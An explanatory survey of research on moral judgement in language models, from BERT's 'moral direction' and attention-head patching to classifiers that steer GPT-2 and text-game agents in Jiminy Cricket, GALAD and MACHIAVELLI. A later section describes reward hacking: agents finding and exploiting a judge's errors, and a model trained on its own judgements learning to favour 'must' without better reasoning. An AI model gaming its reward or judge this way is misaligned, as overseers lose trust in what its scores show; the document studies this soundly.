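The researchers chose the verbs to test using word lists that psychologists use to measure attitudes. The positive list includes "hug", "rainbow" and "vacation", and the negative list includes "vomit", "war" and "ugly". They ranked about 20,000 verbs by how close they lie to each list and kept the 50 at each end. The resulting don'ts include "murder" and "torture" but also "rot" and "miscount", and the dos include "brunch" and "picnic".

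Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *The Moral Choice Machine*, report a correlation of 0.73 between the scores of these verbs and their closeness to the two lists. This is weaker support than it looks, because the lists contain pleasant and unpleasant words. The correlation shows that the scores agree with a measure of pleasantness, but it doesn't involve anyone's judgement of what people ought to do.

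Some of the scores for whole phrases are sensible. "Kill time" scores 0.009 and "kill people" scores −0.047. But "eat animal products" scores lower than "kill people", at −0.061, and "torture prisoners" scores just above zero. The researchers also found that they could raise a score by adding compliments, even though these don't make the action more acceptable. "Harm people" scores −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scores 0.019.

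They then retrained the sentence encoder on old books, news and religious texts, hoping to extract the norms of different periods and cultures. On a mixture of scriptures and national constitutions, "travel to Germany" got the second-highest score of all the actions, although no two consecutive sentences in those texts mention both travel and Germany. A score that changes after retraining is therefore poor evidence of what the new texts say about an action.

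### The moral direction

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, dropped the answers and looked for a single moral direction in BERT's embeddings.

The researchers began with 54 verbs. Some were clearly positive, like "smile" and "congratulate", some clearly negative, like "murder", and others fairly neutral, like "go". They put each verb into the question forms from the earlier work ("Should I smile?", "Is it okay to smile?") and computed an embedding for every question with SBERT, a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences. They then averaged the embeddings of each verb's questions to get one point per verb.

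They then applied *principal component analysis* to the 54 points. This procedure finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It gets no labels telling it which verbs are good. But the researchers had deliberately picked verbs from both extremes, so the contrast between good and bad was likely to be the largest one in the set. They took the first component as the moral direction **m**. A new phrase with embedding **u** gets the score

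score(**u**, **m**) = **u** · **m**

and dividing by the largest absolute score in the study, which belongs to "kill people", puts the results between −1 and 1.

To score the phrase "killing time", the researchers turn it into the question "Should I kill time?", convert the question into an embedding with SBERT, and multiply the embedding by **m** to get a raw score. The paper prints only the rescaled scores, but if the raw score were 3.0 and the raw score for "kill people" were −7.5, the rescaled score would be 3.0 / 7.5 = 0.4, which is the published score. "Killing" on its own gets −0.9, so the embedding evidently reflects the whole phrase and not just the verb. *Language Models have a Moral Dimension* (2021), the group's first preprint on the subject, reports that the older method of comparing questions with answers wrongly gave "killing time" a negative score, −0.1.

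The first component accounts for 25.6% of the variation among the verbs. Schramowski and colleagues incorrectly call this the majority, but it is about twice the 12.1% they found with the encoder from the earlier work. When they picked verbs at random instead, the first component accounted for 14.7% on average, and the scores correlated at best moderately with people's judgements. The direction therefore depends heavily on which verbs the researchers choose, as well as on the model's embeddings.

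### Agreement with people

To check the scores, the researchers put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 crowd workers in ten countries. They rescaled the answers so that 1 means everybody said yes and −1 means everybody said no. "Killing time" got 0.1 from the crowd workers, so about 55% of them approved.

The correlation between BERT's scores and people's answers was 0.78 for the volunteers and 0.79 for the crowd workers, which is strong for a method that uses no human ratings of the phrases it scores. The test is only partly independent, because the verbs in the questions and the verbs used to derive the direction both came from the lists in the earlier work.

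The correlation also seems to come more from BERT separating approved actions from disapproved ones than from it ranking the actions within each group. Crowd workers gave exactly 0.9 to seven of the phrases printed in the paper, but BERT's scores for those seven range from 0.1 (eating and helping old people) to 0.8 (greeting a friend). People also disagreed with each other about "eating meat", which got 0.0 from the volunteers and 0.8 from the crowd workers, while BERT gave it −0.6. The researchers say that scores among the positive actions and among the negative ones are hard to predict.

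They also tested the direction on pairs of statements from the commonsense part of ETHICS. The two statements in a pair often differ by only a few words. For example, one might describe shooting at a paper target and the other shooting at a person. The acceptable statement scored higher on BERT's direction in 84.2% of 966 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The method has had a more mixed record outside English. Hämmerl and colleagues (2023), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, applied it to multilingual models in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese, and also scored film subtitles, which give the same lines in several languages. They found that the models encode differing moral biases, but the differences did not necessarily match differences in people's opinions, so a lower score in Czech than in English doesn't show that Czechs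 disapprove more.

### Filtering toxic text

The direction can also steer a text generator. At each step, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, generates a list of likely next words. Schramowski and colleagues added each candidate word to the text so far, scored the result with BERT's direction and removed the candidates that brought the score below a threshold. They always kept at least five so the generator had words to choose from.

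They tested this on 100,000 prompts, some of them already toxic, and had an automatic tool rate several continuations of each. With the filter switched off, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71% of the toxic prompts. With a threshold of zero it did so for 31%. For the non-toxic prompts the share fell from 29% to 7%. (The paper also gives a figure of 87% for GPT-2 on toxic prompts, but this comes from different sampling settings, so comparing the filter with it would exaggerate the benefit.)

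The direction is clearly useful for this purpose. But insults and threats are unpleasant as well as non-normative, so a filter that detected only unpleasant language might also have done well.

### What else the direction might track

Smiling, welcoming and complimenting are pleasant and, in most situations, normative, while murder is neither. A direction computed from such verbs could measure how pleasant a phrase sounds and still agree well with people's answers. Distinguishing pleasantness from normativity requires unpleasant actions that people expect, such as reporting a colleague's fraud, or pleasant ones that people object to, such as telling jokes at a funeral. The published phrases include few of these. "Helping a thief" is one, and BERT correctly gives it a negative score (−0.2), but the unpleasant word "thief" could also explain that score.

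Besides pleasantness, part of a model might be responding to a word like "should" or "morally", which many prompts contain, whatever action goes with it. Prompted models are also sensitive to such cues. Nearly all the phrases also involve people, so an apparent response to norms could be a response to good or bad things happening to somebody.

Two studies from 2026 use newer models and better controls. They also examine the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a model holds for each word after each of the network's layers.

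### Moral foundations in the layers

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they fed short scenarios to a model and averaged the hidden states at the last word. They then subtracted the average for scenarios about the other foundations, or for breaches of ordinary social conventions. This gave them a direction for each foundation at every layer.

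The comparison with broken conventions partly addresses the doubt about pleasantness. The scenarios on both sides describe people behaving badly, so the subtraction should remove much of the unpleasantness common to bad behaviour. It probably doesn't remove all of it, since cruelty is usually worse than bad manners, and scenarios about care are more likely to mention suffering.

The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts, which were not written for the study and which people had labelled by foundation. They report that the models separate the foundations in a way that matches human judgements. This structure appears during pretraining, and later training changes parts of it. When the researchers added the directions to a model's hidden states while it was answering, its answers shifted in predictable ways.

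Yu and colleagues go rather far in taking the separation as support for theories that morality consists of several distinct concerns and not just harm. A model can hold information about whether a wrong concerns loyalty or care and still use the same components to judge both. Adding a direction also shows only that a model's answers respond to it, and the unaltered model may arrive at its answers in another way.

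### Are there heads for moral judgement?

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked at which components a model uses, studying 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They concentrated on *attention heads*, small components that bring information from earlier words to the current one.

The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words, one describing better behaviour than the other, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They added "is" or "is morally" to the end of each phrase, and the model predicted the next word. A phrase's score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The model's preference on a pair was the difference between the two scores.

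The researchers used *activation patching* to find the heads that matter. They ran a model on the worse version of each pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and recorded how far the score moved. In each model, they picked the ten heads that stood out most when they compared 73 moral pairs with 32 neutral pairs about things like the weather. This selection alone did not establish that these were the model's moral heads.

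The researchers tested the ten heads on new pairs. Some pairs were moral, and others concerned manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, good reasoning or workmanship. The paper calls this second group "normative", a broader sense than the one used for classifiers because it includes actions that break no social rule, such as trimming a hedge badly. A third group described good and bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 of the pairs passed.

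For each pair, the researchers computed these ten heads' share of the total effect of all heads. The table compares the shares between kinds of pair, so 1.00 means that the ten heads matter equally for both. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Share on … divided by share on … | Ending in "is morally" | Ending in "is" |
|---|---|---|
| moral pairs / pairs on other standards | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) |
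| pairs on other standards / pairs about a thing | 1.19 (1.13–1.26) | 1.21 (1.14–1.28) |
| pairs on other standards / pairs about a person, with no conduct judged | 1.11 (1.04–1.19) | 1.00 (0.92–1.09) |

The top row is evidence against the idea that some attention heads specialize in moral judgement, because the same heads contribute about as much when a model judges manners or a risky shortcut as when it judges cruelty.

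The heads' share in the middle row is about a fifth larger than their share for pairs about a thing, such as a good or bad harvest. This difference may not be a response to conduct in particular, because all the pairs about conduct also mention a person doing something. To test this, Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but no norm is at stake, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads have the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about conduct. With it, about half of the original difference remains. This control is a little less secure than the others because three language models, not people, checked the added pairs.

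The researchers also took the pairs on standards other than morality, averaged the difference in hidden state between the better and worse versions, and added it to the models' hidden states. All 14 models then rated moral phrases, phrases on other standards and purely descriptive phrases more favourably. Directions computed from moral pairs alone were similar (cosines of 0.72 to 0.94). In these models, a direction that separates good from bad conduct therefore mostly represents good and bad in general. The researchers did not test BERT, but its moral direction comes from verbs that differ in pleasantness at least as much, so it is unlikely to be more specific to morality.

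Such a score will probably work well as a normative prior when the acceptable action is also the nicer one. It is more likely to fail on necessary but disagreeable actions, like telling a friend the truth about his business plan.

### What happens without the heads

Patching shows that a head can change an answer. To test whether the models depend on the ten heads, Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average, so that it no longer varied from phrase to phrase. This reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 23% with "morally" and 18% without it. Doing the same to ten random heads reduced it by about 1%. On the pairs about other standards, the reductions were slightly larger, at 28% and 21%.

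The heads also matter for sentences written by other people. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37% to 39%, while removing random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

The evidence is weaker when a model has to choose between actions. The researchers showed both versions of a pair as options A and B, and had the model finish the sentence "I choose Option". Removing the heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. However, the reduction exceeded that from every random set in only 6 of the 14 models, and in two models the preference grew. So the finding holds fairly well for verdicts in words like "acceptable" and "wrong", but only in some models for choices between actions.

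Moral verdicts depend on attention heads that aren't specifically moral. A head can be necessary for these verdicts and also be used for other tasks.

### Features that follow a word

The study also gives an example of a cue word misleading researchers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned collection. Researchers like features because many seem to correspond to recognisable ideas. Liga and colleagues searched 14 such collections for features that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones, and found between 37 and 222 in each.

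Most of these features responded to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral phrase with the same ending. Across the collections, their activity on such descriptive phrases was 70% to 99% of their activity on moral ones. When the researchers dropped "morally" from the moral phrases, activity fell to between 1% and 33% of that level. Without the descriptive phrases for comparison, the features would have looked like good evidence of moral concepts.

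Other features did separate moral pairs from pairs about other standards, so the models may still have some moral features. But the autoencoders are poorly suited to finding them, because they reproduced little of the difference between the two versions of a pair.

### Information present and information used

All of this work depends on the distinction between *decoding* information from a model and showing that the model uses it. Researchers decode information by training a simple classifier on a model's internal numbers and checking whether it can predict, for instance, which standard a phrase involves. If it can, the information is there, but the rest of the network may not use it. The same objection applies to the moral direction, because its correlation with human ratings shows what researchers can decode from BERT's embeddings but not how BERT uses them.

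From the output of the ten heads, a classifier could tell which of five standards a pair involved in 83% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on the output of ten random heads also reached 83%, and the original ten contributed about equally to every kind of judgement. The classifier's accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the ten heads process moral questions differently from other questions.

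To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes. Liga and colleagues did this in the eight smallest models, using a direction they associated with words like "morality" and "ethics". Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight, and had a smaller effect or none on the other pairs. These models therefore make some use of the fact that a question is moral, but not much.

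The representations contain information about more than an action's topic. In one test, the researchers compared driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. Most of the words are the same, but people treat the first as a moral failing and the second as mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version in 90% of 23 such comparisons. The models' verdicts were often more severe for the moral version too, though the difference was clear in only 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt.

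## Using the judgement to steer text generators and game-playing agents

The toxicity filter that Schramowski and colleagues built removes words while GPT-2 is writing but leaves GPT-2 unchanged. A language model's verdicts can also be used to train a system. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a number called a *reward*, and adjusts its *policy*, the way it chooses what to do next, to increase its reward. If the reward depends on a language model's verdicts, the system learns to do what that model judges acceptable, including anything it judges acceptable by mistake.

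### Retraining GPT-2

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng and colleagues used a normative classifier to make GPT-2 describe non-normative behaviour less often. They first trained a copy of a small GPT-2 on each of three collections: *Plotto*, the science-fiction plot summaries, and ROCstories, a set of five-sentence stories about everyday events like going for a jog. Each copy then wrote sentences to follow sentences from its collection, and a classifier labelled the results.

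Training a language model normally means reducing its *loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words it should have predicted. The researchers left the loss alone for normative sentences and raised it for the others:

loss for a non-normative sentence = average word loss × (1 + ρβ)

Here ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and β shrinks a little with each round of training. The paper doesn't make clear why the penalty should discourage a sentence, since a higher loss usually pushes a model harder towards the reference words. It also doesn't explain what the reference words are when the model generated the sentence itself. The retrained models still behaved differently. The table gives the share of their sentences that the classifier and a majority of crowd workers labelled non-normative.

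| | Classifier, before and after | People, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 64% → 26% | 58% → 23% |
| *Plotto* | 81% → 59% | 73% → 53% |
| Science fiction | 35% → 16% | 27% → 18% |

By the human labels, non-normative text fell by 61%, 27% and 31% in relative terms. The 61% result, on ROCstories, used a separate classifier trained on newly collected labels, because the classifier trained on the *Goofus & Gallant* comic strip transferred poorly to those stories. For the other two collections, the researchers trained the comic-strip classifier further on labelled examples, so none of the three results is zero-shot.

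The tests on ROCstories and *Plotto* used only about 50 sentences per model, so the 20-point fall on *Plotto* has a margin of error of about 19 points.

The science-fiction test was larger, with 300 sentences per model. After the retraining, the number of flagged sentences fell by 55% by the classifier's count, but by only 31% by people's. The classifier had flagged more sentences than people did before the retraining, and it flagged slightly fewer afterwards. This would be expected if GPT-2 had learned to avoid some harmless sentences that the classifier flagged, while still writing some bad ones that it missed.

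### Three text worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues applied the comic-strip classifier to agents in three small text games they built. In each game, the agent receives a description of its surroundings and picks from a list of allowed commands.

In *Playground World*, the agent plays on a sports team and has to put on its gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, but neither is necessary. In *Superhero World*, it has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can do the informant a favour or beat him up, and it can persuade the robbers to surrender or shoot them. The violent route is shorter, so an agent rewarded only for finishing will prefer it.

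*Clerk World* is a game set in a post office with ten forms scattered around it. The agent earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for completing the task. It can also help customers and a colleague, but each time it does, it loses the reward for one form. Nothing in the game is rude or harmful, so it tests only whether the agent will give up some of its score to be helpful.

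The classifier judges sentences, so each of the agent's actions needed a written description. To keep their own phrasing from influencing the judgements, the researchers had 50 crowd workers describe how somebody would perform each action, and kept three descriptions per action. Whenever the agent acted, the program picked one of the three at random for the classifier to judge. The classifier had been trained only on the comic strip, so all of its judgements were zero-shot.

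### Three rules for combining a verdict with a reward

The classifier gives each description two logits, L_norm for normative and L_nonnorm for non-normative. The researchers tried three ways of using them, naming each after *Goofus & Gallant*:

- GG-pos: new reward = game reward × L_norm
- GG-mix: new reward = game reward × (L_norm − L_nonnorm)
- GG-shaped: new action logit = old action logit × (L_norm − L_nonnorm)

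GG-pos and GG-mix change the agent's reward. GG-shaped instead changes how likely the agent is to pick each action, which is called *policy shaping*.

GG-pos and GG-mix multiply the game's reward, so they provide no direct incentive for a good deed that the game doesn't reward, such as helping a customer in Clerk World. Agents trained with these two rules learned to help almost nobody there. Under the rules as printed, helping earns no normative reward, although Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was merely too small to make up for the lost forms.

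GG-mix would also go wrong in a game with negative rewards. If the game takes away a point for hitting somebody and the classifier's margin is −2, the new reward is −1 × −2, or +2, so the agent would earn points for an action that both the game and the classifier score negatively.

GG-shaped avoids the problem of zero rewards but has a different one. Suppose an agent is choosing between helping and annoying its teammates. Its logits are 1.0 for helping and 1.5 for annoying, and the classifier's margins are +2 and −1. (These numbers, and the arithmetic below, are an invented illustration of the printed rule.)

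| | Help | Annoy | Probability of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| After shaping | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.97 |
| Original logits minus 3 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.38 |
| After shaping | −4.0 | 1.5 | 0.004 |

The rule works as intended in the first two rows. The third row subtracts 3 from both logits, which leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but the rule now makes the agent almost certain to annoy its teammates. Multiplying a negative logit by a positive margin makes it more negative, so approval reduces the chance of an action. Adding the margin would avoid this and give a probability of 0.92 in both cases.

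It is unclear how much this affected the experiments, since the paper doesn't report whether the agents' logits were positive or negative. The agents also trained with the rule in place, so they may have learned to compensate for it.

### What the agents did

In Superhero World, an ordinary agent learned to take the violent route. The GG-pos and GG-mix agents took the normative route almost every time, while the GG-shaped agent took it less consistently, though still more than half the time. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the classifier misjudging some of the crowd workers' wordings, which could move the same action up the ranking on one turn and down on the next.

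In Playground World, about 40% of the actions that the GG-pos and GG-shaped agents took were normative by the paper's measure. The researchers count an action as task-oriented if it lies on the shortest path to the goal, and count any other action as normative unless it makes the agent fail. Taken literally, this definition would count annoying a teammate as normative. The 40% is therefore good evidence that the agents did things the task didn't require, but much weaker evidence that those things were kind.

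Only the GG-shaped agent helped people much in Clerk World. It took two to six times as many normative actions as the others, but achieved only about 40% of the best task score. The researchers attribute the low score to altruism, which is partly right, because the game deducts a form's reward for each act of help. But they note that the score fell later in training without any increase in normative actions, so helping can't explain all of the loss.

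The classifier's scores suggest another possible cause. As the figures for helping and annoying teammates already showed, it barely separated some good actions from bad ones. The published averages for other actions are stranger:

| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | +0.090 |
| Ignore the meeting | 0.320 | 0.190 | +0.130 |
| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
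| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

The classifier rated walking south as less normative than beating an informant. North, east and west also got negative gaps. An agent that has to walk around a post office looking for forms will do badly if its judge gives walking low scores, and this may explain some of the lost score. The table shows rescaled averages, but the agents used the raw logits, so it is only a rough guide to the scores they received.

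Finally, the researchers trained GG-mix agents on one set of crowd workers' wordings at a time, keeping the game, the actions and the rule the same. In Superhero World, the agents strongly preferred normative actions with two of the three sets. With the third, the classifier gave some actions the opposite of the correct label, and the agent learned a mixture of good and bad behaviour.

### Jiminy Cricket

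These three games are tiny, and the researchers designed them around moral choices. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) instead used 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s, with 1,838 locations in total. These games often reward bad behaviour. On the routes expert players take, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral by the paper's labels.

Computer science students spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and marking each place where an action had moral significance. They labelled an action immoral if something about it was bad, even if the circumstances might justify it, and graded its severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. Because the labels are attached to the code, they cover everything an agent might do. The researchers intended the labels for evaluating agents, not for training them.

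The judge was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS. The agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, which is called the action's *Q-value*. If the judge's immorality score for an action exceeds a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the action's Q-value, which is enough to ban it in practice.

| | Immorality per game | Share of the game completed |
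|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| RoBERTa as judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Students' labels as judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The judge reduced immorality by 39%, with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its tables.) The last row shows what the same method could do with a judge that always agreed with the labels. RoBERTa prevented about 41% of the immorality that such a judge would have prevented.

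RoBERTa's accuracy on the hard test set of ETHICS was only 63.4%, so it isn't surprising that it missed a lot. The program also gave it each action only as a short sentence starting with "I", with no description of the scene. A sentence like "I take the lamp" doesn't show whose lamp it is.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used the verdict to reduce the reward, subtracting 0.5 for each immoral action. This was less effective than banning actions. Immorality was 2.15 with RoBERTa as the judge and still 1.26 with the students' labels. With a penalty, an agent may still take an immoral action if it earns enough points. But a penalty is applied after the action, when its consequences are visible, and sometimes those consequences are needed to judge whether the action was wrong.

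The claim that the judge doesn't reduce performance rests on agents that all completed less than 4% of the games. The expert routes complete the games fully, with an immorality score of 14.12, and few of their immoral actions are unnecessary. A capable agent would therefore probably face a much harder choice between winning and behaving well.

### GALAD

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) applied the judgements earlier, while training the model that suggests an agent's commands. Players of text adventures can type almost anything, so agents often rely on a small language model to suggest a few sensible commands. The researchers trained such a model on transcripts of other games and used Delphi to estimate P(bad), the probability that an action was bad, for every action in them. They then weighted each example's loss by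 1 − P(bad). If Delphi gave breaking a window a 90% probability of being bad, that example counted a tenth as much as one with a probability of zero.

The resulting agent, GALAD, rarely proposes actions that Delphi rates as wrong, so fewer need to be blocked. This also takes much less compute than running Delphi on every move, which would be very slow because the model is so large. Here Delphi was given the scene as well as the action.

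The paper reports that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with the Jiminy Cricket agent, but this figure is for harm divided by progress through the game, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26, and the rest of the improvement came from GALAD getting slightly further. These scores ignore severity, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above. Using the benchmark's own labels to steer GALAD reduced harm to 0.45, so most of the remaining harm was avoidable.

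Giving GALAD additional judgements from a smaller version of Delphi didn't help. When the researchers used these judgements to steer its choices during play, harm rose slightly to 1.33. When they used them to reduce the reward, harm was 1.53 and completion fell from 3.76% to 2.45%.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also checked the students' labels. They showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments from the games, along with the 15 turns before each, and asked whether the agent's action was good or bad. The workers agreed with the students 67% of the time and with each other 83% of the time. They matched the students' full label, including severity and who was affected, only 24% of the time. Some of the disagreement with the students presumably comes from context, since the students had to label breaking into a house as bad whatever the reason.

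An agent that follows the students' labels gets an almost perfect score because the same labels determine the score, which complicates the comparison with a perfect judge. Other people might object to some of the agent's actions and accept some that it avoids.

### MACHIAVELLI and filtering a finished agent

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from 2023, is larger still. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 134 text games with over 572,000 scenarios. Labels mark violations such as deception, stealing and killing, as well as harm to other characters' wellbeing and attempts to gain power. The paper is unclear about who made the labels, mentioning experts in one place and crowd workers in another.

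Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to change how an agent behaves without retraining it. They first trained agents to win and then fine-tuned a classifier for each kind of violation, using ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. During play, they mix two sets of probabilities for the available actions:

final probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The classifier gives higher probabilities to actions that look less like violations, and α sets how much weight those probabilities get. With α at 0.5, an action that the agent would take 90% of the time still has at least a 45% chance, however low the classifier's probability for it. Unlike the ban in Jiminy Cricket, the mixture doesn't rule out any action unless α is close to 1.

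The researchers compared this with an agent from the original benchmark that used an "artificial conscience" during training, a classifier that lowers the Q-values of actions it judges harmful. The table covers ten games. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and violations are relative to an agent that acts at random.

| | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to win | 29.7 | 162 |
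| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Filter, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Filter using the true labels | 13.1 | 82 |
| Random agent | 12.0 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their filter aligns agents better than the earlier method. For total violations, though, the conscience seems to offer the better trade-off. It lost two points and reduced violations almost as much as the filter at α = 0.5, which lost 14. The filter's advantage is clearer for specific violations, because each filtered agent targeted one of them. When it targeted deception, the filter at α = 0.5 reduced it to 79, compared with 98 for the conscience. For killing, the two were about equal at that setting, but the filter reached 50 when the classifier had full control.

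Reducing one kind of violation sometimes increased another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is the alternative to killing in the games. That may be a good trade-off, but someone who looked only at the killing score would miss it. The researchers also used the filter in reverse, changing which actions it favoured to push the agent with a conscience back towards violations.

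The classifiers' average accuracy was 88.8%, and they found 89.6% of the violations, but most of their warnings about rare violations could still be wrong. In the test data, killing and trespassing each have about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A classifier with exactly the average figures would find 90 of the 100 killings but also flag about 2,240 harmless actions, so only 4% of its warnings would be right. This is only an illustration, since the classifiers for killing and trespassing may be better than average. False alarms on this scale would help explain why an agent that follows the classifier alone scores no more points than a random one.

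### How training finds the judge's errors

An agent will encounter a judge's errors more often than the judge's accuracy on a test set would suggest, because the agent selects which actions are judged. It tries many actions and repeats those that bring the most reward.

Suppose a game has ten non-normative shortcuts and one longer, acceptable route, and the judge has a 90% chance of catching each shortcut, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An agent that tries all ten will find any shortcut the judge misses and keep using it, because it is the quickest way to win. The judge therefore fails to prevent misconduct in about 65% of such games, and in about 96% of games with 30 shortcuts. Real errors are not independent, which would change the numbers, but more options and more attempts still give an agent more chances to find a mistake.

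Reward exploitation is a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how a policy can exploit cases where the reward model is confident but wrong, and adds that every extra reward term gives the policy something else to exploit. This applies to a normative score too, even when it is meant to make the agent safer.

An agent can exploit its judge's mistakes without understanding the judge or intending to deceive it. In Superhero World, the agent that learned from the misjudged wordings was doing what earned the most reward. An agent will also learn to avoid harmless actions, such as walking south, if its judge wrongly labels them non-normative.

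The game experiments provide only limited evidence of how serious this problem is. In Jiminy Cricket, the agent with a judge behaved better than the one without at every stage of training, and there was no sign that it learned to get round the judge. But an agent that completes under 4% of a game hasn't explored much of it, and a more capable one would find more of the judge's errors.

Filtering an agent's actions with a classifier has an advantage over rewarding the agent according to the classifier's verdicts, and this may sometimes justify a lower score. The agents that Mujtaba and colleagues filtered had finished training before the classifier was applied, so they could not learn its weaknesses. The filter will still let some violations through, but the agents have not learned to seek those out.

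### Rewarding a model for its own moral arguments

Recent studies have applied reinforcement learning to language models' answers to moral questions. *MoralReason* (2025) trains models to follow a chosen moral framework, such as utilitarianism, and rewards both the decision and the reasoning behind it. It builds on 680 ambiguous scenarios that people had annotated.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a model's own judgements to reward it. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, argue each one from five ethical perspectives. For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers and compared them in pairs, judging which was better argued. Answers that won more comparisons earned more reward. The reward depended on the quality of an argument rather than a verdict on an action, but the study is useful here because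 the researchers tested the judge and the trained model separately.

The judge did fairly well on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. When it gave the same answer regardless of which argument came first, it agreed with people 78.5% of the time, and 93.3% on the pairs where their preference was strongest.

During training, the model began to write "must" and "should" far more often. The reward favoured these words more than any other feature of style the researchers measured. The model's answers became more decisive, but its judgement did not improve. On a test where it chose a fable's moral from five options, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

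The judge shares its weights with the model, so training changed it too. Its agreement with people stayed almost the same on the pairs it could resolve both before and after training (82.4% before, 82.2% after). But the judge became less reliable in a way this figure doesn't measure, because the share of pairs on which it declared a tie or changed its answer when the order was swapped rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

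A three-point drop on one test of a small model is modest and doesn't prove that the model was exploiting its judge. Training on long arguments might have made it slightly worse at fables for some other reason. The preference for "must" is stronger evidence, because the researchers could trace it to the reward.

To find out whether a judge still works after a system has been trained with it, researchers need independent labels for what that system does. In Jiminy Cricket, the students' annotations provide these labels because they cover every action an agent can take. For GPT-2, Peng and colleagues had to hire people to read the retrained models' sentences.

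## Comparisons with surveys of people's judgements

Most of the labels used for the classifiers and the text games came from small groups, such as the writers of one magazine or a team of students. In a survey, many people answer the same question, so the average doesn't depend on one person's taste, and the spread of answers shows how much people disagree.

### Predicting the average rating

Strimling and colleagues compared four models' estimates for their 555 scenarios, such as reading in church, with ratings that 555 Americans gave in January 2023. (The matching numbers are a coincidence.) The sample was fairly balanced by gender, age, politics and education, and each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9.

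For each model, the researchers calculated how far its estimates were from people's average, and then did the same for each participant's own ratings.

| | Mean error | Participants it beat | Participants it beat when rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

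GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average answer than any participant's were. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, which put them at a slight disadvantage, but even when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates, only two of the 555 participants did better. R² ranged from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.91 for GPT-5.

Beating individual participants is easier than it sounds, because their ratings vary widely. Each scenario had about 40 ratings, and the standard error of its average was typically 0.32, so ratings of the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, one person's rating is typically about 1.6 points from the average. Even a perfect estimate of average American opinion would miss the sample's average by about 0.25 points, because only about 40 people rated each scenario. By this rough estimate,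 GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is much closer to the best possible score than to a typical participant's.

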